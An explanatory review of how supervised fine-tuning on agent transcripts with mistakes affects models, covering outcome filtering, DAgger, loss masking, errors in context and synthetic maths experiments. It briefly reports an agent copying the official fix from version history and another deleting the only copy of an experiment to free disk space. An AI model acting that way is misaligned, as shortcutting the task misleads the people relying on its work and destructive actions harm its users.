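# Training language models on transcripts that contain mistakes

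## Why train on transcripts that contain mistakes at all?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then on smaller sets of examples that show the behaviour they want. Many of those examples are transcripts, which are full records of a model's work on a task, including the prompt, reasoning, actions, tool results and answer. Research papers often call them trajectories. Transcripts of real work usually contain mistakes. A model that ends up fixing a bug may first have opened the wrong file, mistyped a command or followed a false theory for ten steps. Anyone who wants to train a second model on that transcript has to decide what to do about the mistakes, which is hard because some of them are followed by a demonstration of how to recover.

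### What a model learns from a transcript

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to predict the tokens of given example transcripts. The training program works through the transcript in order. At each position the model reads everything so far and puts out its probabilities for the next token. The program then looks up the token that the transcript actually has there and adjusts the model's weights so that this token becomes more probable. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, writes the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

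$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)]$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded response at turn $t$, including both reasoning and action, and $h_t$ is everything visible before that turn. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the model assigns to that response with its current weights $\theta$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as it shrinks, regardless of whether the response was good.

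Training treats the transcript as two parts. The tokens of $y_t$ are targets, which means training raises their probability. The tokens of $h_t$ are context, which the model uses to predict later tokens but is not trained to produce. Prompts and tool results are normally context only, because when the model is in use, the user writes the prompt and the computer returns the tool result. The model never has to write either, and if it were trained to write tool results, it might start to make them up.

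The same split can turn a whole transcript into context. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the mistakes in other agents' runs. They left the runs out of the loss so that the model would learn to write the analysis rather than reproduce the runs. Context still strongly affects what a model learns, because the model learns which responses fit which contexts.

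### A running example

A coding agent fixing a bug asks its file viewer for lines 345 to 381 of a file that has only 380 lines. The viewer returns an error message that gives the true length. The agent writes that the file is shorter than it had assumed, asks for lines 345 to 380, and reads the code. The recovery is made up for illustration, but the error message is real. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) include it in *SWE-Lego* among the avoidable errors of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model whose runs they collected to train smaller ones.

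The request for line 381 is a flawed step, which is model-written text that the trained model should not imitate. The transcript is a correction trace because the model later recognises the flaw and fixes it. Plain SFT treats both requests as targets because both are model-written, so training raises the probability of the wrong request as well as the right one.

How much harm that does, and what a developer might do about it, depends on how the rest of the run goes. If the agent recovers as described and its fix passes the tests, the transcript contains a *corrected slip*. If the agent instead ignores the error message, guesses what the end of the file contains, and happens to guess well enough to pass, the transcript contains an *uncorrected slip in a successful run*, and nothing later in the text marks the step as wrong. If the agent recovers and finds the faulty function but then writes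 a fix that fails, the transcript contains *good steps in a failed run*.

An agent commits *misconduct* when what it sets out to do is wrong, even if every command runs and the tests pass. For example, it might look up the official fix in the project's version history instead of working it out, as Tao and colleagues caught their agent doing.

### Keeping only the runs that succeed

The simplest policy is to ignore these distinctions and select transcripts by outcome. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a strong model attempts each task several times, a program checks the results, and the developer discards the failures and runs SFT on the rest. In a typical case, *SWE-Mirror*, Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025) had two Claude models make three attempts at each of about 15,000 coding tasks, with at most 100 rounds per attempt. An attempt counted only if the agent declared itself finished and its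 patch passed every test that the reference fix passes. They kept 6,431 of some 45,000 attempts, about one in seven. The policy is appealing because it requires a test suite but no judgement about individual steps.

That is also its weakness, because a passing test checks only the final patch, not the steps that led to it. Rahman and colleagues had human annotators locate the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Among the software runs that solved their task, 44% contained a mistake. In computer use, where agents work in a terminal, the share was 23%. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence then available, and led away from a solution. A failed attempt to read a file would probably not qualify, so these figures leave out small slips like the one in the running example.

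*From Patches to Trajectories* found other problems in the runs that this filter keeps. Of the retained runs, 7.6% from one strong model and 9.3% from another had used all 100 steps allowed without finishing normally and had passed the tests more or less by accident. Between 7% and 9% of file views returned to text the agent had already seen. The paper instead builds transcripts piece by piece, using the developers' real patch as a hidden guide to which steps make progress. Models trained on these transcripts solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real GitHub issues, than models trained on outcome-filtered runs. The advantage remained when the amounts of training data were equal. Because the method removes repetition and lucky guesses as well as outright errors, the gain cannot be attributed entirely to removing mistakes, but it does show that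 successful runs vary considerably in how useful they are for training.

Filtering by outcome also wastes training data. In the same paper, between 65% and 70% of the tasks contributed nothing to training because the strong model never passed the tests. Those are presumably the hard tasks, where a student model has the most to learn. In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, the first mistake came on average at step 17.8 of 27.8, so well over half of a typical failed run was sound.

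Tao and colleagues tried to recover some of this by adding 4,000 failed runs, in which the agent had found the right file but not the right fix, to 14,100 successful ones. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.0% to 42.2%, or six more issues out of 500. The gain is small and the training set had grown by more than a quarter, so the result is better evidence that such runs do no harm than that the model learns anything special from their good steps.

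One could answer the complaint about flawed successes by filtering harder and keeping only runs without any mistake. But then the corrected slips go as well, and with them every example of recovery. Even the ordinary filter removes many. When computer-use agents noticed their first mistake, Rahman and colleagues report, they still solved the task only 18% of the time, so a developer who keeps the solved runs discards more than four in five of the runs in which such an agent saw that something was wrong. (A language model, not a person, judged whether the agent had noticed.)

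A third way is to prevent the mistake during collection. Tao and colleagues did this for malformed requests to the file viewer, using software that cut out-of-range requests down to the lines that exist. In a trial on 100 tasks, runs averaged 62.5 turns with the repair and 66.6 without it. But the repaired transcripts contain neither the error message nor a response to it, so a model trained on them will first encounter that message after deployment.

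### Why clean demonstrations fall short

Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before it came up in language models. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) recalls a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving. On a real road, it gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training data had no examples of getting back to the middle of a lane.

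Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a learner imitating an expert picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert gets into, its chance of making at least one mistake over a task of $T$ steps is at most about $T\epsilon$. That mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. Up to $T$ steps may remain, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a task of 30 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.9 mistakes per run, compared with 0.03 if errors were independent. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems that attain it.

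The quadratic growth disappears if the learner also has the low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. So $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. It is small when an agent makes a request past the end of a file, because the mistake adds only one more request. It is very large when an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, as happened in one of the runs Rahman and colleagues examined, because practice at recovery would not bring the data back.

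To get a learner into that better position, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on an expert's demonstrations of the task. Then the learner itself acts and makes mistakes, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner trains again on the earlier data plus these labelled situations, and the cycle repeats. In the new data, the learner's mistake is part of the context and the expert's recovery is the target. The mistakes are also on-policy errors, meaning that the model in training made them itself. A transcript from a stronger model contains that model's mistakes, which may be different.

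They tested the method on two video games. In a kart race on a track with no barriers, a learner that saw only a human's good laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart completely stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. Its imitator would get stuck against obstacles because the expert had never been in that position. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it received labels for those positions and learned to get free.

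The gain is sometimes smaller. In handwriting recognition, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program reads a word letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue, and an earlier mistake affects only a small part of its next input.

### When earlier errors stay in the context

An earlier mistake greatly affects what a language model writes next, because the model's own words stay in its context and it predicts from them. Long tasks would be hard even without this effect. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$, so at 99% per step, its chance of making no errors falls to about 50% after 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests whether $p$ stays constant.

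The task was deliberately simple, with no planning required and everything the model needed available in its context. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model must add its number to a running sum. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Nearly all the models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on.

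That decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share of errors while keeping length and format the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone did little to hurt their accuracy, but they too got worse as the errors increased. A likely explanation is that models are trained to continue text plausibly, so they continue a text full of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

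Qwen3 models that think at length before each answer did not lose accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success, may have weakened the models' habit of continuing the text, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The effect of earlier mistakes therefore depends on the model. It probably also occurs in tasks other than sums. The same researchers read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked similar, though they cautioned that such judgements are subjective.

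In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested a case close to the running example on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate tool calls, the probability of a particular faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message had entered the context. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced most of the rise, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text, which the models tend to copy. These models are much smaller than the ones used for serious work in 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

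The evidence for larger agents is observational. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. Part of that gap must come from difficulty, since hard parts of a task produce clusters of mistakes regardless of what is in the context.

Even if errors in the context do damage, hiding them from an agent can remove information it needs to repair their effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's mistake, unlike an error in a written sum, usually leaves something behind, such as a wrong database entry or a broken file. They froze 319 runs at a point where an agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history, and let either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When they rewrote the history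 to show the agent saving the right value, the share of remaining items the model got right fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the error and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The rewritten history also contained the correct value, so the value alone does not explain the difference, although the two edits also differed in who appeared to be speaking and where the value appeared. A model that will have to work from histories containing mistakes therefore needs to learn how to use them.

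## How can learning a correction also teach the mistake?

A correction trace can show a model how to continue from a history that contains a mistake. But Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Physics of Language Models* that the model might also learn to write the wrong step where it would otherwise have written the right one. Much of the answer can be worked out from the loss, without running an experiment.

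### What each part of a correction trace teaches

Let $x$ be everything in the transcript up to the slip, $e$ the error, $r$ the recognition and $c$ the correction. In the running example, $e$ is the request for lines 345 to 381, $r$ is the remark that the file is shorter than the agent had assumed, and $c$ is the request for lines 345 to 380. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so its logarithm is a sum:

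$$\log p(e,r,c \mid x) = \log p(e \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x,e) + \log p(c \mid x,e,r)$$

The viewer's error message, which comes between $e$ and $r$, is context only and adds no term.

SFT raises this sum. Only raising $\log p(e \mid x)$ directly makes the error more probable. Raising the other two terms teaches the model to notice and then fix an error already in its context. The three terms can vary independently. For example, a model could make the bad request once in a thousand visits and recover every time, or make it on every visit and never notice.

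The sum has no term $\log p(c \mid x)$, the log-probability of asking for the right lines on the first attempt. A correction trace rewards the right request only when it follows the wrong one. If first attempts improve after training on such traces, the improvement must come from other examples in the data or from the model generalising beyond what the loss rewards.

### The error rate moves towards the rate in the data

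The term that rewards the error does less harm than it would alone, because the training set usually also contains transcripts in which the teacher (the model that wrote them) got the same kind of step right. Each of those examples makes the correct step more probable and, since probabilities sum to one, the error less probable.

Suppose the teacher errs on a share $q$ of its visits to such a step, and the student (the model in training) currently errs with probability $p$. The student's average loss on the choice between erring and not erring is

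$$\ell(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The pull towards $q$ is easiest to see by counting. If the student's tendency to err is a single adjustable number (its log-odds), an example that contains the error pushes that number up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and an example without the error pushes it down by an amount proportional to $p$. Surprising examples push harder.

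Suppose a student model makes an error 10% of the time and its teacher makes it 3% of the time. Of 1,000 examples from the teacher, 30 contain the error, and each pushes the student's error rate up with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 27. The other 970 each push it down with a strength of 0.1, for a total of 97. So the student's error rate falls, even though the developer has masked none of the 30 errors. If 30% of the examples contained the error, the totals would be 270 up and 70 down, and the student's error rate would rise.

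*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a learner that minimises this loss reproduces the average behaviour of its sources, so its samples can never be better on average than the best source. The proof assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this behaviour in GPT-2, a small older language model, after fine-tuning it on passages about fictional people and places by simulated experts who each got a fixed share of the facts wrong. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of the experts when its probabilities were not adjusted for sampling.

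A real fine-tuning run only partly meets these assumptions. It may stop well before $p$ reaches $q$, or repeat a small dataset until the model memorises particular errors. The student may also be unable to match its teacher. If the teacher avoids the bad request by using a file length it saw forty steps earlier, and the student cannot do that, more examples will not bring the student's error rate down to 3%. $q$ is also a rate for a particular kind of situation, so a teacher that errs on 3% of steps overall may err on half of the hard ones.

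How the examples are selected can matter more than any of this, because the student learns from the error rate in the training set, which can differ from the teacher's. Suppose a developer wants to teach recovery and keeps all 30 of the examples with a corrected error but only one in ten of the 970 clean ones. The error now appears in 30 of 127 examples, or about 24%, and the student's rate should rise from 10% towards that figure, even though the teacher makes the error less often than the student. If the set contains only correction traces for this step, the rate is 100%.

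If the student wrote the transcripts itself and the developer trains on all of them, $q$ equals $p$ and the pushes cancel on average. The student then learns from the recognition and the correction, and there is no direct reason to expect its first-attempt error rate to change.

### What changes when the developer masks the error

Loss masking multiplies each token's loss by a weight $m_i$, which is 0 for the tokens of the flawed step and 1 for the rest:

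$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Masking the error removes $\log p(e \mid x)$ and keeps the other two terms. In the count above, the 30 upward pushes disappear and the 970 downward pushes remain, so the student's target probability for the error falls from the teacher's 3% to zero. For every other option $y$, the target becomes $p(y \mid x)/(1-q)$, the teacher's probability of choosing $y$ given that it did not err.

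Masking the error works only where clean examples of the step exist. If every example of the step contains the error and the developer masks them all, a student that made the error 10% of the time before training gets no signal from the loss to make it less often.

*Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) in effect tests the decomposition, though its subject is privacy. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted an odd three-word phrase into 100 emails, added a fixed notice at the end of each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the collection. The phrase corresponds to $e$ and the notice to $r$. Without masking, the model produced the phrase unprompted in 6% of samples, and when given the phrase it added the notice 75% of the time. With the phrase masked, these rates were 0% and 89%. They drew only 100 samples per condition, so the rise from 75% to 89%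 may not mean much, but the masked model did learn to respond to the phrase without learning to write it. In a second test, with a made-up email signature, the model trained without masking completed the signature every time from its opening words, and the model trained with masking never did.

But GPT-2 had no tendency to write that phrase or that signature beforehand, whereas a student usually already makes the teacher's kind of mistake. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer parallel. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on answers about fictional authors, with and without masking the authors' names. Before training, the model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question. This fell to 34.3% after ordinary training and 4.1% after masked training. The masked model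 wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject, even though the loss didn't penalise names. Sentences without a name probably supplied the alternative, as the 970 clean examples do in the count above.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

The argument so far applies to a model that samples, choosing each option in proportion to its probability. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable option, so the total probability of error matters less than how that probability is split among the possible errors.

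Let the model err with probability $p$, divided equally among $k$ wrong options, and let $m$ right options share the rest equally. Greedy decoding picks a right option when

$$\frac{1-p}{m} > \frac{p}{k}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{k}{k+m}$$

Ye and colleagues describe data that are wrong half the time, with two right options and eight possible errors. Each right option then has a probability of 0.25 and each error 0.0625. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly makes an error in half of its samples but never under greedy decoding. If a single recurring error replaced the eight, it would have a probability of 0.5, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. With two right options and one recurring error, greedy decoding avoids the error only if the error rate is below one third.

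Lower sampling temperatures fall between the two. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so they sum to one. The scattered errors drop from 50% of samples to 20%, while the single recurring error rises from 50% to 67%.

Experiments support the favourable half of this. In one of Abreu and colleagues' tests, 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games. One model trained only on players rated up to 1000 and another trained only on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The gain came mainly from a small number of positions in which weak players blunder in different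 ways. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' less varied moves left fewer scattered errors to average out.

Real mistakes are often shared. Abreu and colleagues point out that people without expertise tend to hold the same misconceptions, in which case the most common answer is wrong. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that when a model learned addition from its own answers, structured errors, such as dropped digits, did more damage than uniformly random ones, and that the model came to memorise mistakes it had trained on repeatedly. A developer who collects every transcript from one teacher model should expect recurring errors, because the same model wrote them all.

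The condition can be harder to meet in text, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time rather than a whole step. Different mistakes that begin with the same token can then act as one recurring error. Suppose an agent should look at the code before changing it. The two right actions begin with "open" and "search", and the eight wrong ones all begin with "edit" but name different files. With the same numbers as before, "open" and "search" each have a probability of 0.25, while "edit" has the combined probability of all eight errors, 0.5. The agent therefore starts an edit, even though each edit is less probable than either right action.

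### Routes that masking leaves open

Removing $\log p(e \mid x)$ removes the direct reward for the error, but the error's probability may still change because a masked token still affects training as context.

The model uses the same weights to process the error and to predict the next step. To predict the recognition and correction of the error well, it has to form a useful internal representation of the error. Wang and colleagues note that the losses on later tokens continue to train that representation even when the loss on the error itself is zero. This training may also change how likely the model is to write the error. It could equally help the model apply the correction on its first attempt.

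The evidence that this route does harm is weak. Wang and colleagues also trained their model on toxic posts with the toxic sentences masked. As they increased the amount of such text, the model's output became somewhat more toxic, though much less so than without masking. The increase could come from a leak through shared weights, from toxic sentences that their automatic classifier missed, or from the unmasked sentences around the toxic ones.

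*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that masking a token can change behaviour well beyond that token. The paper compares two models trained on the same data, which contains an invented marker token throughout. One model was trained to predict the marker, while the other only read it because the marker was masked. The two behaved equally well at first, but after further training on risky advice, the model that had only read the marker was markedly safer. The paper describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

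Masking a flawed step excludes it from the training targets, but later text may depend on the same error. Suppose an agent guesses what the end of a file contains and then writes a fix that relies on the guess. If only the guess is masked, the model is still trained to write the fix.

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) tested how much it matters whether later steps depend on an error. They fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on written-out calculations. In one version, they changed digits after the calculation was complete, so later steps did not inherit the errors. The model still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits wrong. In another version, they introduced errors during the calculation and let them propagate. The model failed at every task when the noise intensity was above 0.5. They masked nothing, and propagating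 errors corrupt more of the text and often lengthen it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of errors that remain after masking. It does suggest that a mask has to cover everything that inherits the error.

Masking can also fail when the later text is entirely correct. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary text with wrong ones, which they used only as targets, only as context, or as both. They compared random replacements with plausible ones chosen by a small language model. Plausible errors did less damage than random ones when used as targets, but more when used as context. The mistakes in a model's transcripts are presumably plausible ones, since a model chose them.

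They then masked the loss only at the positions they had corrupted with plausible errors. If the damage came from learning to predict the wrong tokens, this should have repaired it. But the mask made one model slightly worse and left another unchanged. The mask also removed a tenth of all training targets, which may account for some of this. When they instead kept the loss and added an input signal marking the same tokens as unreliable, they recovered about 40% of the damage in both models.

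This is the strongest evidence that masking can miss the source of the harm, but it applies only partly to correction traces. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the models predicted clean text, not how often they made mistakes. In their data, the text also continues as if the right token were there, so the model learns to predict a continuation that contradicts its context. The closest equivalent in a transcript is a mistake that nobody notices and that the later text does not reflect. In a correction trace, the text that recognizes the error follows naturally from it. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that making a wrong token more plausible increased its damage as context only when the continuation did not fit it. This suggests that masking should work better on corrected mistakes than on uncorrected ones, although they did not test either kind of transcript.

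**Learning to write as an author who makes mistakes.** A language model predicts text partly from cues about who is writing. Several mistakes on a page suggest a careless author, who is likely to make more. Masking the loss on these mistakes does not remove the cue, because they stay in the context.

Training data can directly teach a model to follow one mistake with another. Mistakes came in clusters in the software runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, so a student model that matched those runs would err far more often after a mistake than after a correct step. If a developer masks only the first mistake in each run, the student still trains on the later ones.

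Finished models do show the association, as in the running sums of Sinha and colleagues. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution along with the problem, and accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The new answers resembled the wrong draft in structure, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. The effect varied widely. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that performance fell by a further 14% or more as the number of times a wrong answer was repeated in the conversation rose from one to five.

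These experiments test models at inference time. They show that errors in the context encourage more errors, but not that training on correction traces creates or strengthens this tendency. If anything, the terms for $r$ and $c$ should weaken it, since they reward correct text after an error. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar by fine-tuning models to start over after judging a draft to be wrong. Accuracy improved, but remained below the level the models reached without the draft.

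A more worrying possibility is that the student learns the slips as part of how the author behaves and makes more of them on first attempts, before its context contains any error. For ordinary slips this is conjecture. The closest evidence from training comes from models that learned a narrow kind of misconduct and then behaved badly elsewhere, but a slip such as requesting one line too many reveals much less about its author than misconduct does.

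## Do models trained on corrected mistakes make them more often?

To test their own warning, Ye and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on maths solutions in which up to half of the steps began with a mistake and its correction. These models solved more problems than models trained on clean solutions, and masking the mistakes barely changed how many they solved. But the models trained at the highest error rate made many more mistakes on the way to the right answer.

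### Wrong steps inserted into school maths

A program wrote the problems. They look like primary-school word problems, such as how many backpacks the film studios in a school hold, and each quantity depends on others that the solver has to work out first. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the sums easy, so the hard part is choosing what order to compute the quantities in. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and then computes it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. GPT-4 also makes this mistake on these problems.

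To build a correction trace, the program adds mistakes of this kind on purpose. Before each sentence, with probability $p$, it names a quantity that the solver cannot compute yet and follows it with a special marker that means "go back". It then draws again, so a second mistake follows the first with probability $p$, and so on. The expected number of mistakes before each right step is

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

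which is 0.25 at $p = 0.2$ and 1 at $p = 0.5$.

The models had the design of the smallest GPT-2, with roughly 100 million parameters, and trained only on these problems. Each trained on the same number of tokens. Corrected mistakes use some of those tokens, so a model trained on them had fewer problems to learn from than the clean model, and extra data cannot explain its advantage. In parallel runs, Ye and colleagues masked the wrongly named quantity and kept the go-back marker and the right step as targets. They tested each model on 4,096 problems of each type. Some needed up to 32 operations, although no training problem needed more than 21. A solution counted only if a program verified every intermediate step.

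The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets, in per cent. The last two columns are for data that is easier to produce, in which the program uses later steps of the solution as mistakes.

| Rate $p$ | Mistakes per step in the data | Real mistakes | Real mistakes, masked | Later steps as mistakes | Later steps, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 91.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
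| 0.1 | 0.11 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 74.6 | 73.1 |

With real mistakes, accuracy rises with the error rate, and it rises most on the hardest problems. On one set of problems with 23 operations, it rose from 78% after clean training to 94% at an error rate of 0.5. Masking changes average accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It can have a larger effect on single test sets, but the effect is positive on some and negative on others. At an error rate of 0.2, masking lowered accuracy on 23-operation problems from 91.6% to 87.8% when the facts came before the question, and raised it from 88.3% to 90.9% when the question came first. Each of these figures is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of decoding, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

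Other researchers mask the mistakes anyway. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which trains a model to continue from its own faulty attempts, leaves the whole faulty part out of the loss to avoid reinforcing its mistakes. Wu and colleagues also masked the errors they injected into a fifth of their training examples. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means neither experiment can show what happens when the errors stay in the loss.

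Part of the gain in accuracy must come from recovery, because a model that has never seen the go-back marker cannot withdraw a wrong step. Ye and colleagues tried to give the clean model that ability by adding a detector, which used the model's internal activations to check each sentence and made the model rewrite any that looked wrong. The detector was right 99% of the time, yet accuracy on one of the 23-operation sets rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for the best model trained on corrected mistakes. They conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from drawing another sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a perfect detector raised the clean model's accuracy considerably more. Some of the shortfall therefore came from the detector's rare errors, not from the model's inability to find a better step.

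### How many mistakes the models made

A model can make more mistakes and still be more accurate if it corrects them, so Ye and colleagues also counted how often each model used the go-back marker. In correct solutions, the model trained without masking at a rate of 0.2 used it fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At a rate of 0.5, the count in these solutions rose to between 2 and 4, and masking reduced it. In failed solutions, the models went back more often, without success.

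Both counts are far below those in the training data. A long problem that takes 15 sentences to solve would contain about 4 mistakes in the training data at a rate of 0.2, and 15 at a rate of 0.5. So the first model made less than a tenth as many mistakes as its training data contained, and the second made between an eighth and a quarter as many.

A developer will care more about the comparison with the clean model, which Ye and colleagues do not make directly, but a rough version is possible. The clean model cannot go back, so any mistake spoils its solution. It failed on 22% of the 23-operation problems, so it made a mistake in about one in five. The model trained at a rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, so at most 30% of its correct solutions contained a mistake. These figures are too close to show whether training at that rate made first attempts worse or better. The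 model trained at a rate of 0.5 made two to four mistakes per problem, roughly ten times as many as the clean model, but it was also the most accurate of the unmasked models. Unmasked training at that rate taught the model to make mistakes, but also to correct them well enough to outweigh the harm.

The decoding settings lower the mistake counts. The models wrote their solutions either by greedy decoding or by a beam search, which carries four partial solutions forward at once and favours the more probable ones. The program drew its mistakes evenly from all the quantities that were not ready, and greedy decoding tends to avoid errors spread out in this way. At a mistake rate of 0.5, it no longer avoids them wherever the right options outnumber the wrong ones, which may be why the count jumps. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would probably have produced counts much closer to those in the data.

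Real transcripts differ from these data, mostly in ways that make training on them riskier. An agent's mistakes are more likely to recur, and later steps often build on them. In the maths data, each mistake is only a name, which the next token withdraws before the solver has computed anything from it. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, the experiment covers a single family of problems, and the corrected mistakes were included from the start of training. Developers normally fine-tune a model that already writes well, and Ye and colleagues had much less success when they added corrected mistakes during fine-tuning, adjusting only a small part of the model.

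### Corrections of steps that were not wrong

Most collections of worked solutions contain no mistakes, and inventing realistic ones requires understanding the problem. Ye and colleagues therefore used a program that picked a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution, named it too early and followed it with the go-back marker. This method works with any step-by-step solution, and up to a rate of 0.2 it helped about as much as real mistakes did. At a rate of 0.5, average accuracy fell to 74.6%, well below that of clean training, and accuracy on one set of the longest problems was 51%.

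A likely reason is that some of these mistakes are fake. A quantity that appears later in the solution may already be computable, in which case the trace withdraws a valid step. The model then learns to abandon correct steps, which it would not learn from the data with real mistakes, where the go-back marker never follows a valid choice. Masking would not prevent this, because it covers the name of the quantity but leaves the marker as a target. Consistent with this, masked training at a rate of 0.5 did no better, at 73.1%, and models trained on fake mistakes went back more often than models trained on real ones.

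A second variant drew its mistakes from every quantity in the problem that had not come up yet, including those the solution never needs. These mistakes should turn out to be valid next steps less often, and at a rate of 0.5 accuracy fell only to 88.9%. But this variant also helped less at low rates, with a best average of 93.5%, so withdrawing valid steps cannot be the whole explanation.

Agents' transcripts contain needless corrections too, for example when an agent doubts a correct fix, undoes it and then restores it. If the explanation above is right, these could do more damage than a real mistake followed by a real correction, and a developer who masks only wrong steps would still train the model on them.

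### Sampling from a model trained on faulty text

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models of similar size on strings of a few hundred symbols from an artificial grammar. They broke the grammar's rules in a chosen fraction of the training strings and left the errors uncorrected. When a trained model generated strings without a prompt, at a temperature of 1 rather than with greedy decoding, the share of broken strings was close to that fraction, as expected from the training loss.

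The model's behaviour also depended on what it had read so far. After a correct opening of 50 symbols it mostly continued correctly, but after an opening with errors it always made more. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch. It limits the damage from training on mistakes, because a correct opening keeps the model writing like a careful author rather than a careless one. Correction traces may offer less of this protection. The same author makes mistakes and gets things right within one transcript, so a correct history is weaker evidence that the next step will be correct.

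At low temperatures, models trained on faulty strings recovered from errors better than models trained on clean ones. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models openings that contained errors and checked whether they could finish the string as the grammar requires. Models trained on clean strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Models trained on faulty strings succeeded 79%, 82% or 60% of the time, depending on the kind of error, even when every training string was eligible for corruption. The same training data could therefore lead to a high error rate or good recovery, depending on the temperature and the opening.

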